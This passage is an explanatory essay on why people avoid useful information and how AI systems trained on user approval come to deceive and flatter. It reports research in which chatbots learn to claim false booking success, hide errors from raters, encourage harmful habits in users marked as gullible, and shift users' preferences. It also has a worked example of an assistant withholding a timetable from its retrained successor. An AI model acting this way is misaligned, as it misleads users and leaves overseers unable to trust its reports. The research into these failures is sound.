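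The researchers also checked whether people ignored information when dividing money between two charities, and when one option was simply better. When people chose between money for themselves and money for a charity, a third of the failures to look came from people who never looked in any setting, which suggests inattention. Another 19% came from people who looked only when there was no trade-off. Only 21% came from people who avoided the information solely when their own money was at stake and who turned selfish when they could avoid it. The overall rate of ignorance in this study was low, at 23%, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere.

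People can also avoid information for generous reasons. Grossman and Hua cite two studies in which some people avoided learning their *own* payoffs, apparently so that temptation wouldn't stop them from being generous. They describe this behavior as rare and easily disrupted by small changes in the set-up. In the study by tho Pesch and colleagues, people who avoided information only when dividing money between two charities were unusually generous in general. They may have been reluctant to choose between a fair division and one that gave the charities more in total.

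### What an AI would learn from these choices

Suppose an assistant has to learn how much its owner cares about other people so that it can shop for the owner. It has seen the owner play the game twice. The owner chose the equal split when the payoffs were visible, but took the $6 without looking when they were hidden, and the recipient got $1.

If the assistant records only who got what, it will count one generous choice and one selfish one. But taking the $6 without looking reveals nothing about $\alpha$, because the recipient could expect $3 from either option. Any evidence about $\alpha$ must come from the decision not to look. The same error would distort estimates for a whole population. In the original experiment, an assistant that recorded only the results of the conflicting version would class 26% of people as selfish if the payoffs were visible, and 63% if they were initially hidden.

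A more careful assistant keeps track of what the owner knew, but the owner's two decisions still contradict each other. Choosing the equal split implies that $\alpha$ is above one quarter, but someone with an $\alpha$ that high should have looked. If the assistant assumes that people make errors according to the $e^{\beta R}$ rule, with $\beta=1$, the $\alpha$ that best fits both decisions is about 0.46, which in effect means trusting the informed choice and treating the failure to look as a mistake.

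That is a good reading of an inattentive owner, but not of one who wanted an excuse, because such a person chose the equal split to avoid feeling selfish. The difference matters when the assistant shops for the owner. Suppose it must choose between two products with the same payoffs as in the game, with a worker at the supplier as the recipient, and it can check for free which product is better for the worker. The owner might be generous, with $\alpha=\tfrac12$, or might be the decider who doesn't care about the recipient but would pay $2 to avoid feeling selfish.

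| | Generous owner | Owner who wants to avoid feeling selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Buy A without checking | 7.5 | 6 |
| Check, and buy whichever is better for the worker | 8 | 5.5 |

If the assistant assigns these two owners equal probability, both policies are worth 6.75. A small change in the probabilities, or in the scale it uses to compare the two owners' satisfaction, can then determine which policy it chooses.

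More observations can help the agent tell the owners apart. It could watch whether the owner also fails to look when only other people's money is at stake, as in the experiments by Exley and Kessler and by tho Pesch and colleagues. It could also ask the question separately and require an answer, which would at least reduce failures to look that come from inattention.

Even if the assistant works out the motive, someone still has to decide whether the informed or the ignorant choice should count. The informed choice is clearly the better guide for inattentive owners, and the evidence suggests that they outnumber owners seeking an excuse. The answer is less clear for owners who want an excuse. Counting their informed choice would hold them to a standard that they meet only when they can't avoid seeing the consequences. Counting their ignorant choice would let them use the assistant to hurt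 people without having to know about it, and the worker's interests would count only as far as the owner cared about them. A designer who wants those interests to count for more has to build that in, because more data about the owner's preferences won't supply it.

Owners could also choose an assistant that doesn't tell them whom their choices hurt. Grossman and Hua describe an experiment in which advisers who knew the payoffs competed for deciders' business. Deciders who didn't want the information picked advisers who would withhold it. Having more forthcoming advisers available had little effect on how many deciders stayed ignorant or how generous deciders were.

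An assistant could learn all this about its owner without sharing the owner's reluctance to look. The value learner in the shopping example has no self-image to protect. It has a reason to check on the worker if it thinks the owner may be generous. If it is sure the owner doesn't care, the information is useless but not unpleasant. An AI trained to imitate people's choices might also copy their failures to look, but only tests on AI models can show whether it does.

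## People who avoid news about their health, their money and themselves

People sometimes turn down free, useful information about their own lives, even when they have no selfish choice to excuse. Economists have two main explanations. One is that beliefs can be pleasant or painful in themselves, so bad news hurts long before anything bad happens. The other is that people don't trust their later selves to use the information well.

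### A test that few people take

Huntington's disease is an inherited disorder of the nervous system. It usually appears between the ages of 30 and 50, and people die about 20 years later. Someone with an affected parent has a 50% chance of carrying the gene that causes it. Since 1993, a blood test has been able to show for certain whether they carry it. There is no cure, but the result would help them decide when to have children, when to retire and what to do with their money.

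Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, used data on 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who were at risk of Huntington's disease and had not taken the genetic test for it when they joined the study. A clinician examined them for signs of the disease about every nine months for up to ten years, without telling them the result. Participants also reported events in their lives and estimated their chance of carrying the gene. About 7% took the test during the study, and only about 5% did so before any signs appeared.

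The laboratory charges $200 to $300 for the test, and counselling can double that. But only 20% of participants said the expense was an important reason for not testing, and 8% said the same of the time it took, while 60% said they preferred to live with uncertainty. In Canada, where people don't have to worry about losing health insurance, the testing rate was only slightly higher.

The untested were also far too optimistic. When clinicians were at least 99% confident that people had the disease, those people's own estimates averaged 52%, and 11% of them said they had no chance of carrying the gene. Most of the untested also acted as if they didn't carry it. People who knew they carried the gene were more than twice as likely to retire as people who knew they didn't, but those who were unsure retired at about the same rate as the non-carriers.

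This optimism may also arise because the disease stops people from noticing its signs, a possibility raised by the title of a later paper, *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*. Oster and colleagues answer a similar worry about confusion by pointing out that people with few signs, whose minds the disease had probably not yet affected much, also failed to adjust their estimates. They add that confusion alone wouldn't consistently make the estimates too low.

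### When a belief has a value of its own

The simplest way to include feelings about the future is to add them to the ordinary expected utility. Let $q$ be the probability of being healthy that a person ends up believing, and let $f(q)$ be how good it feels to live with that belief. The person then maximises

$$E[u]+E[f(q)].$$

By Good's theorem, free evidence can't lower the first term, but it can lower the second. Suppose someone with a 50% chance of having an illness is offered a free test. Their feelings are worth 10 if they are sure they are healthy, 8 if they don't know, and 0 if they are sure they are ill. If they are ill, knowing also lets them plan for it, which is worth 4. Without the test they get 8. With it they get 10 half the time and 4 the other half, or 7 on average. They refuse the test, although it would improve their planning by 2 on average.

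The refusal depends on the shape of $f$. If not knowing felt like 5, halfway between the two certainties, the good and bad news would cancel out and the person would take the test to help them plan. Evidence makes this person feel worse on average only if the graph of $f$ bends downwards.

People sometimes pay to avoid such evidence. *Information Avoidance*, a 2017 review by Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, describes an experiment in which Ganguly and Tasoff offered people tests for two incurable herpes viruses. Five per cent gave up $10 to avoid the result for the first virus, and 16% did so for the second, which most participants considered more serious. In another study in the review, 33% to 47% of people wanted a genetic test for an untreatable condition, compared with 80% to 93% when a treatment existed. That fits the formula, since a treatment makes the information more useful.

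But a curve that always bends downwards predicts much more avoidance than researchers observe. Golman and colleagues point out that people will even pay for information they can't use. In *The Thrill of Gradual Learning* (2024), Gul, Natenzon and colleagues had 125 students pick one of three boxes. When only one box contained a prize, most students wanted the other two opened first, so that their hopes would rise gradually or vanish at once. When two boxes contained prizes, students were more inclined to have their own box opened straight away. A function of the final belief alone can't describe these preferences, because the students cared about how their hopes changed along the way.

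The formula also leaves out the optimism that Oster and colleagues found. They therefore use a model in which an untested person can choose what to believe but must act on that belief. If $p$ is the true probability of carrying the gene and $\pi$ the one the person adopts, they maximise

$$\delta\,E_\pi[u]+E_p[u],$$

where $\delta$ is the weight of anticipation. Suppose a healthy person who plans for health gets 1, an ill person who plans for illness gets 0, and the wrong plan costs either of them 0.4. With $p=0.5$ and $\delta=0.6$, an untested person does best by believing they are healthy. Anticipation is worth 0.6 and the outcome averages 0.3, for a total of 0.9. A tested person can't pretend, and gets 0.5 from the outcome and 0.3 from anticipation, or 0.8 on average. The test costs this person the freedom to be optimistic. Without that freedom, they would get 0.48 untested and would gladly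 take it.

As long as an untested person lives as if healthy, a free test is worth $p(\Omega-\delta)$, where $p$ is the risk of illness, $\Omega$ is the loss from not having planned for it, and $\delta$ is the loss from anticipating it. Someone whose $\delta$ is larger than $\Omega$ always refuses the test. If $\Omega$ is larger, the test's value rises with the risk, up to a point. Consistent with this, people in the study were more likely to get tested as their signs got worse.

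People at 90% risk still live as if healthy. A model that leaves out feelings about the future can explain this only if planning for illness and staying healthy is at least nine times as bad as planning for health and falling ill. Oster and colleagues asked 300 members of the public whether they would rather retire too early or too late, and they split evenly. This is weak evidence against such a large difference, since the survey didn't measure how strongly people felt and didn't select people at risk. A model of wishful thinking also fits most of the data about equally well. The study gives good reason to think that feelings about the future matter, but doesn't settle how.

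### Investors who look when the market rises

Investors can also avoid bad news by waiting to check their accounts. In *The ostrich effect*, Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009) counted how often people checked their accounts online. They compared each day's stock index with its average over the previous four days, and controlled for trading, the day of the week, and either a time trend or the previous day's count.

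| | Swedish state pension accounts, 2002–2004 | Vanguard accounts in the US, 2006–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Average per day | 9,761 checks without a trade | 416,916 logins |
| Extra when the index is 1% higher | 120 to 140 | 18,000 to 23,000 |
| As a share of the average | just over 1% | about 5% |

In their model, the investor will learn everything eventually and only chooses when. Looking makes news feel stronger by a proportion $\alpha$. An investor who doesn't look adjusts their expectations less, so that a proportion $\theta$ of the gain or loss is still to be felt later. If the market news so far is $m$ and the investor is otherwise indifferent to risk, looking now rather than later is worth

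$$(\alpha-\theta)\,m.$$

When $\alpha$ is larger than $\theta$, the investor checks their portfolio after good news and waits after bad news. An investor who only wanted to know whether to trade would have most reason to check after a large move in either direction.

The data are daily totals, so they can't show who stopped looking. Newspapers might also write more about rising markets, though Karlsson and colleagues knew of no evidence that they do. Golman and colleagues report a later study in which Sicherman and others followed individual retirement savers for two years, and found that those who avoided looking in 2007 tended to do so again in 2008. The savers also looked more than once on some weekends, when the market was closed and there was nothing new to see. These repeat logins rose and fell with the market even more closely than weekday ones, so people seem to choose what to dwell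 on as well as what to learn. The World Economic Forum's *What is the 'ostrich effect' and how does it affect your personal finances?* (2018) summarises a further study, of logins to bank accounts and a smartphone app, which also found that people avoid bad news.

It is less clear that these investors lose by waiting. Golman and colleagues suggest that not looking may stop some people from selling in a panic. If so, the second explanation applies, because ignorance helps them by changing what they do.

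### Keeping a later self in the dark

Many people give extra weight to whatever is immediate. They plan on Monday to eat sensibly on Friday, then want cake when Friday comes. Suppose indulging on Friday gives 4 units of pleasure at once and does some harm years later. On Monday both are in the future, so the person weighs them equally and wants to indulge only if the harm is below 4 units. On Friday the person counts the harm at half its size and will indulge if it is below 8 units.

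The harm is equally likely to be 6 or 14, and on Monday the person can find out which for free. If they don't find out, Friday's self expects a harm of 10, counts it as 5, and abstains. If they learn that it is 14, Friday's self still abstains. But if they learn that it is 6, Friday's self counts it as 3 and indulges, which is a loss of 2 by Monday's standards. The harm is 6 half the time, so finding out has an expected value of −1 on Monday, and the person should refuse the information.

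Good news harms the person here because it leads them to indulge when the risk, though lower than they feared, is still too high to make indulging a good idea. If the two possible harms were 2 and 18, Friday's self would indulge only when Monday's self would want it to, and the information would be worth +1.

Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, analyse a longer version of this problem. A person repeatedly decides whether to consume something with an unknown effect on their future welfare, and can learn more about the effect for free before each decision. They may choose to stop learning while still unsure, because a reassuring result would tempt their later selves to consume it. The paper shows that the person can do better this way than by learning everything. Golman and colleagues illustrate the idea with non-smokers who overestimate the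 dangers of smoking and avoid the true figures because knowing them might lead them to start.

These people update correctly and feel no dread. Good's proof fails because it uses one utility function both to choose the later act and to judge it. If the present self has utility $u$ and the later self will choose the act $a_v(e)$ that is best by a different function $v$, looking is worth

$$V_{\text{look}}=\sum_e p(e)\sum_s p(s\mid e)\,u(a_v(e),s),$$

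which can be lower than the value of not looking. Galanis (2021) describes the missing property, dynamic consistency: a plan is best by the person's earlier preferences if and only if it is best by their later ones. As with risk-weighting agents, a person who could commit to a plan in advance would have no reason to stay ignorant.

### Ignorance that protects confidence

Bénabou and Tirole (2002), in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, apply Carrillo and Mariotti's idea to people's knowledge of their own abilities. Tomorrow, a person will decide whether to make an effort that costs $c$ and later brings a benefit $V$ with probability $\theta$, their ability. Today they want to make the effort if $\theta V>c$. Tomorrow the cost will be immediate, and they will make the effort only if $\beta\theta V>c$, where $\beta$ is below 1. If their ability is between $c/V$ and $c/(\beta V)$, learning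 it makes them give up an effort that they think today is worthwhile.

Suppose the effort costs 3, success is worth 10, and $\beta=0.6$. Today's self wants to try if the chance of success is above 30%, but tomorrow's self will try only if it is above 50%. The table shows three people who can each take a free test of their ability.

| Possible chances of success, equally likely | Value today without the test | Value today with the test |
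|---|---|---|
| 40% or 80% | 3 | 2.5 |
| 20% or 100% | 3 | 3.5 |
| 20% or 70% | 0 | 2 |

The first person should avoid the test, since a bad result would put them off a project that is still worth doing. The second should take it, since a bad result would save them from wasted effort. The third currently lacks the confidence to try, and only good news can change that. Bénabou and Tirole show that if someone avoids information to protect their confidence, anyone more confident, in a sense they define precisely, will avoid it too. A person may even harm their own performance by getting drunk before an exam, so that the result won't reveal how able they are.

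Golman and colleagues describe an experiment by Huck, Szech and Wenner that fits this account. Participants did tedious tasks for €1 or €0.10 per task, and some could choose whether to find out their rate before starting. Almost a third of those given the choice declined, and they did as well as people who knew they were on the high rate and clearly better than people who knew they were on the low one. In another experiment in the review, museum visitors could bet for free on a student's grade. More of them refused to learn how much they could win when the bet was on the student doing badly (58%) than when it was on a good grade (43%), apparently because they didn't want the money to tempt them.

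Avoiding information can also help people give in to temptation. In *Strategic Self-Ignorance*, 58% of participants ignored free information about the calories in a meal, and those at risk then ate significantly more. Not knowing gave them an excuse to indulge, much as willful ignorance gives people an excuse to act selfishly.

### Could a value learner dread an answer?

The train assistant has no $f(q)$ in its objective. Its beliefs matter only because they affect what it does, so it gains nothing by avoiding an unwelcome answer. Gul and colleagues note that a standard expected-utility maximiser has no preference about how or when it receives information it can't use.

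Designers could accidentally give an assistant something like dread. They can't observe whether its owner is satisfied, so they might base the reward on the assistant's own estimate. Suppose the assistant has booked a fast train, is 60% sure that this was right, and earns 1 point whenever it is more than 50% sure. It gets the point if it doesn't ask the owner, but has a 40% chance of losing it if it does. So it doesn't ask, even if the owner could still change the ticket. If it were only 40% sure, it would ask, because it would have no point to lose and a 40% chance of gaining one.

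If the reward were equal to the estimate, asking would not change the estimate on average, so the assistant would have no reason to avoid the answer. This holds only if the assistant updates honestly. If it could influence its estimate, for instance by deleting complaints before counting them, it would be in the position of Oster and colleagues' untested patients, and a clear answer would take away that influence.

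Oster and colleagues argue that patients who refuse the test aren't making a mistake, because their peace of mind is part of their welfare. This argument doesn't apply to an assistant's reward for feeling sure, which is not part of its owner's welfare, so designers lose nothing by removing it. The owner's dread still matters, so an assistant that finds a test result in its owner's email has reason both to read it and to find out whether the owner wants to know.

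### A later self with a different objective

A machine could more easily share people's distrust of a later self, because that distrust doesn't require feelings. Whether it does depends on how a message from the owner affects the assistant's objective. Suppose again that there is a 60% chance that the owner wants the fast train. One assistant wants to book whichever train the owner prefers, and treats the message as evidence of that preference. Another currently wants to book the fast train, which is worth 10 to it, and a message asking for the slow train would replace that goal.

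| | Doesn't read the message | Reads the message |
|---|---|---|
| Message is evidence about a fixed aim | 6 | 10 |
| Message can replace the present goal | 10 | 6 |

Both assistants would act identically after reading. The first keeps the same goal throughout, but the second judges its later choice by a goal it will no longer have by then, as Monday's self judges Friday's. The child whose answer sets its goal is different, because it judges each future by the goal it will have in that future. Like the robot that avoids its user and collects rocks, the second assistant also has to foresee that its goal would change.

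The comparison with people is loose in three ways. Friday's self will want the cake whatever Monday's self learns, and ignorance affects only what Friday's self does, whereas the second assistant's later self will exist only if the assistant reads the message. People also usually agree with their later selves about most choices, but a correction can completely reverse a machine's goal. Finally, Monday's self has some claim to be the better judge, while people usually correct a machine because its present goal is wrong.

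A closer match is an assistant that knows its developers will retrain it next week and can decide what to leave in its notes. Jakobsen (2017), in *Dynamic (In)Consistency and the Value of Information*, studies the general case, in which one decision maker ranks sources of information that a second, with different preferences or beliefs, will use. Suppose the assistant now values an hour of its owner's time at £20, and after retraining will value it at £10. The fast train costs £15 extra and saves either one hour or three, with equal probability, and the timetable shows which. Without the timetable, the retrained assistant will expect to save two hours and book the fast train, which gives an average net benefit of £25 by the present assistant's values. With the timetable, it will book the slow train whenever the fast one saves only an hour, and that average falls to £22.50. The present assistant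 therefore does better by its own standard if it leaves the timetable out of the notes.

If the owner's time is really worth £10, the owner loses when the assistant doesn't pass on the timetable. The retrained assistant would produce an average benefit of £7.50 with the timetable and £5 without it. An assistant that was unsure how much its owner valued an hour, and trusted the retraining to reflect the true value, would pass the timetable on.

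## Chatbots trained on their users' approval

A chatbot can come to steer the evidence about what people want without reasoning about the consequences, because its developers use people's approval to decide which of its habits to strengthen. The assistant that leaves the timetable out of its notes, by contrast, first works out what its retrained successor would do with the timetable.

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning). Many add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people pick which of two replies to the same prompt they prefer. A separate reward model learns to predict these choices, usually on the assumption that people make mistakes according to the same $e^{\beta R}$ rule as the programmer choosing between two settings. The developers then adjust the chatbot to make replies with a high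 predicted reward more likely. They can also use users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which cost nothing to collect.

### How a habit grows without a plan

Suppose a chatbot books tickets through a system that sometimes fails. When a booking fails, the chatbot admits it 99% of the time and happens to say that the booking went through 1% of the time. Users can't see the booking system. They give a thumbs-up 10% of the time when told about the failure and 80% of the time when told that the booking went through. The developers train the next version to imitate the replies that got a thumbs-up, and then repeat the process.

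Each round multiplies the odds of a lie by eight. The share of lies goes from 1% to 7.5%, then 39%, 84% and 98%.

Unlike the agents in the earlier sections, the chatbot never predicts a rating or compares plans. If a planner learned that nobody would rate its next reply, it would have no reason to lie in it, but a chatbot trained into the habit of lying would lie anyway. However, training can only strengthen what the chatbot already does occasionally, whereas a planner could think of a new trick and use it the first time it was needed.

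A value learner would not develop this habit, because it would discount a thumbs-up obtained with a false message, just as it discounts the answer to a leading question. The training process counts that thumbs-up in full, as if approval were the goal rather than evidence of it. Good's theorem does not cover an agent whose evidence is also its reward.

### An experiment with simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced such habits in an experiment. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. In each round, it talked to users simulated by other language models, which rated its replies. The researchers then trained it to imitate the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations and avoid the lowest-rated sixteenth, and continued until the ratings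 stopped rising.

| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat with someone drawn to a harmful habit | Support for the habit | Encourage drinking, theft or violence |
| Booking a ticket when the booking tool fails | No mention of the error | Claim success, talk the user out of the booking, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Advice about trying something risky | The user tries it and enjoys it | Leave out the risks |
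| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although in most of the settings the original model almost never behaved this way. Larger models from a different family, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned it too.

In the therapy setting, most real users probably wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging their worst impulses. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some of the users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving everyone else sensible advice. Encouraging harmful habits in everyone would have earned it low ratings from the other 98%. But each conversation began with notes about the user, and the gameable users' notes contained hints that they were gullible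 or dependent on the chatbot. A model that adjusts its replies to such hints gets high ratings from both groups. The effect didn't depend on those particular hints, and the model still identified gameable users when the notes didn't describe anyone as gullible.

One of the two remedies the researchers tried was to mix ordinary safety training into every round. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data, but it did improve the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Even before this remedy, those tests missed most of the harmful behaviour, and they missed all of it when the model targeted only 2% of users.

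The other remedy was to have a second language model screen out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped claiming false successes and instead learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather. The screening model often failed to recognise this as harmful. Screening had removed one way of avoiding a bad rating, but training still rewarded the model for avoiding one.

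These results can be explained without assuming that the model planned to manipulate users. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it sometimes described manipulating the user, nearly always for the user's own good. But training had rewarded only the replies, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches them. Williams and colleagues think the model was probably justifying what it had already learned to do, which they call "motivated reasoning".

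The experiments involved no real users, and the researchers concede that some of the settings are unrealistic, especially the one where users take risky advice and report back happily in the same conversation. They cite a study by Wen and others that did use human raters, in which training on ratings taught models to mislead people about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct. The simulations show how little gameable feedback it takes to teach a model to manipulate, but not how much of that feedback real users give.

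### Raters who see only part of what happened

The false booking message doesn't depend on a gullible user. Anyone who can't see the booking tool might believe it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what happens when a rater sees only part of what an AI did. The rater forms a belief about the rest and rates the result accordingly, so training maximises not the true value $G(s)$ of what happened, $s$, but

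$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B\big(s'\mid o(s)\big)\,G(s'),$$

where $o(s)$ is what the rater saw and $B$ is the rater's belief, given what they saw, about what happened.

In one of their examples, an AI installs software and can suppress the error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a failure with a visible error is worth −4, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −5, because nobody knows to fix it. Not trying is worth 0. The installation works half the time, and success always produces a message. If the log is blank, the AI either failed and hid the error or never tried.

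| | True value | Score from a rater who thinks a blank log is 50% likely to hide a failure | Score from a rater who thinks it is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install, showing errors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Install, hiding errors | 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| Don't try | 0 | −2.5 | −4.5 |

An AI trained on the more trusting rater's scores learns to hide its errors. Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation* when an AI gets a higher score by making the rater overestimate its results.

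The suspicious rater avoids that problem but can cause another. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time. Then the AI shouldn't try, since trying is worth −3 on average. But the suspicious rater gives a blank log −4.5, so the AI learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, to avoid leaving the log blank. This is *overjustification*, in which the AI gives up real value so that the rater won't underestimate it. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much work they have done and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

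They prove that, under two conditions, any policy that ratings favour but that isn't truly best must inflate, overjustify or do both. The conditions are that the same events always look the same to the rater, and that the ratings don't rank the truly best policy first. The AI here hides things because doing so raises its score, whereas an assistant that shares its user's objective may hide things only when that helps the user.

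One remedy is to give the learning algorithm information about what the rater could see and probably believed. In four small tests with a simulated rater, ordinary training failed every time, while the corrected version found the best policy in three. In the fourth, the ratings didn't reveal how the rater felt about hidden errors. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the AI was suppressing errors, so the ratings reveal only an average of the values the rater places on the two cases, and more ratings won't separate them. The remedy also requires someone to know what raters believe about things they can't see. Small mistakes about this do little harm when the ratings contain enough information, but a chatbot's many users don't all believe the same things.

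### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and began to withdraw the update three days after completing its release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This tendency to tell people what they want to hear is called sycophancy.

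The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial alone. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI didn't estimate how much each change had contributed, so its assessment is good evidence that ratings played a part but not that they were the main cause.

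The checks before release failed to catch the model's sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the model because of the users' response. The trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped to train the model. Because these ratings measure approval, they make a model that has learned to win approval look better.

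### How much of the flattery comes from ratings

Researchers have since questioned whether human ratings are to blame for sycophancy in general. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training. One of their benchmarks measures how far a model protects the user's self-image when giving advice:

| Model | After learning to predict text | After supervised fine-tuning | After training on preferences |
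|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 41% | 77% | 74% |
| OLMo 3 | 53% | 84% | 88% |
| Tülu 3 | 48% | 75% | 74% |

Most of the increase in sycophancy came from training the models to imitate example answers, before any training on preferences. Across three benchmarks and three models, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four.

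The ratings also favour agreement less than one might expect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human comparisons. The preferred reply was more agreeable than its rival more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of this preference appeared where the user was right and the reply should have agreed. Even so, a model trained on these comparisons could learn to agree without learning to distinguish those cases from ones where the user is wrong.

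Groups of raters differed widely, which the averages don't show. When users made moral or interpersonal claims that were wrong, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models for themselves, preferred the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. Raters in a dataset designed to capture diverse values from five countries slightly preferred the less agreeable reply.

These studies undermine the simple story that people love flattery and models learn it from them. They are less reassuring about live feedback, because the models that Yang and colleagues tested hadn't been trained repeatedly on their own users' thumbs-up ratings, as Williams and colleagues simulated. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked at real ratings from users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, and found that approval rates were higher than usual for conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower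 the user. Such conversations were a small share of the total, and the paper acknowledges that some people may genuinely want to defer to a machine. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies didn't reliably give such conversations lower scores.

Developers can also create sycophancy without collecting any ratings. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11 points when the user had stated a belief. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points on average across 14 models. Profiles like these also allowed the model in the simulations to find the 2% of users.

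### The rating, the preference and the question

The false booking message changes the user's rating but not what the user wants, which is still a ticket. The user will regret the thumbs-up on reaching the airport without one. Developers can catch this by asking for the rating later, or by getting it from someone who can see the booking tool. Williams and colleagues call this behavior feedback gaming. They distinguish it from feedback tampering, in which the system changes the standards the person uses to judge the system.

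Suppose the chatbot instead persuades the user, over several months, that travel isn't worth the trouble. It has influenced the user's *preference*. A later rating won't show this, because the user is still satisfied and gives a sincere rating.

A chatbot can also avoid the *question* by talking the user out of the trip before the failure comes up. The user then never rates how it handled the failure, and its developers never learn that anything went wrong. Training on approval can also discourage a chatbot from asking useful questions. Take the assistant that is 60% sure its owner wants the fast train. Suppose owners approve of a booking whenever it is right, but only 40% approve of a reply that asks which train they want. If developers train on the rating of each reply, booking at once gets 60% approval and asking gets 40%, so the assistant stops asking, even though asking would let it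 book the right train every time. Rating the whole conversation after the booking would favor asking, unless owners found the question very annoying.

Counting a chatbot's questions wouldn't be a reliable test for avoidance. In the booking experiment, the model sometimes avoided admitting the error by asking the user for more information, as though it hadn't yet tried to book.

Trying to stop a model from flattering its users can make it ignore them. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that reducing users' influence on a model can make it less reliable if it also stops responding to good reasons. For example, a user who says "I think you've misread the date" may be right. The experiments behind this warning are preliminary, but a model that keeps its answer whatever the user says is ignoring the evidence that a value learner needs.

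### When the preference itself changes

In its first statement about the withdrawn update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people come to regret, but it could make influence over preferences worse, because a system that aims at satisfaction months from now has time to change what satisfies people.

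*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* provides a model of this problem. At each step $t$ the person has a state of mind $\theta_t$, which covers their beliefs and emotions as well as their preferences, and which determines the reward function $R_{\theta_t}$ by which they judge what the AI does. The AI's actions can change the next state of mind. A system that maximises the person's satisfaction as they feel it at each moment therefore maximises

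$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world and $a_t$ the AI's action.

In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob hates this at first, and the first showing is worth −100 to him. But it turns him into a believer, and each later showing is worth +100. Suppose that doing nothing is always worth 0. Over $n$ steps, showing Bob conspiracy theories every time is worth

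$$-100+100(n-1)=100(n-2).$$

This is positive for three or more steps, so the AI converts him. The same three steps are worth −300 by Bob's original standards and +300 by his new ones. He would now give the AI excellent ratings.

The paper points out that a different story with exactly the same numbers can make the influence look desirable. Suppose the AI gets Bob to go running, which he hates the first time and loves from then on. The original Bob may seem the obvious one to listen to about the conspiracy theories, but listening to him would also count against the running. A formula that uses only the numbers gives the same result in both cases.

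The paper compares eight definitions of what an aligned AI should maximise, and two further examples help to test them. In one, Derek's AI could motivate him to become a poet, which he longs to do even though it would make him miserable. In the other, a recommender system can show people clickbait, which they enjoy in the moment but which makes them trust its recommendations less.

| What the AI should satisfy | What goes wrong |
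|---|---|
| The preferences the person has at each moment | It converts Bob if it has at least three steps |
| The preferences the person ends up with | It converts Bob even if it has only one step |
| The preferences the person started with | If Bob starts as a believer, it keeps him one; it makes Derek a poet |
| The preferences the person would have had at each moment without the AI | It can't help people improve on these preferences; it still makes Derek a poet |
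| The preferences at each moment, provided that the AI doesn't alter how they develop | It can often do nothing useful |
| The preferences at each moment, looking only one step ahead | It shows clickbait, and it can't carry out longer plans |
| One set of preferences that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose the set, and satisfying it can still push the person away from it |
| Every set of preferences the person could come to have, each of which must rate the AI at least as highly as its absence | In Bob's case, only doing nothing qualifies |

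Ordinary training on human ratings is closest to the second row, because people rate a reply after they have read it. If the reply changed their minds, they rate it according to their new views.

Each of the eight definitions either allows influence that people could reasonably object to or leaves the AI with little to do. The examples show only that each one fails in some case, not that every possible definition must fail, and one that fails for Derek may work well for an assistant that books trains. The last definition is the most attractive, because an AI that satisfies it is never worse than no AI by any standard the person might come to hold. But any one of those standards can then rule out something the AI might do, even a standard the person would hold only after being manipulated.

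Changing how far ahead the system looks doesn't solve the problem either. A system that looks one step ahead has no reason to convert Bob, because the gains don't outweigh the losses that soon, but it does have reason to use clickbait, whose drawbacks come later. Looking further ahead discourages clickbait but gives the system reason to convert Bob. The paper proves a general version of this for a person with two possible sets of preferences who can't return to the first after leaving it. If they would be more satisfied on average in the long run after the change than they could be without it, a system that maximises satisfaction at each moment will cause the change, provided it looks far enough ahead.

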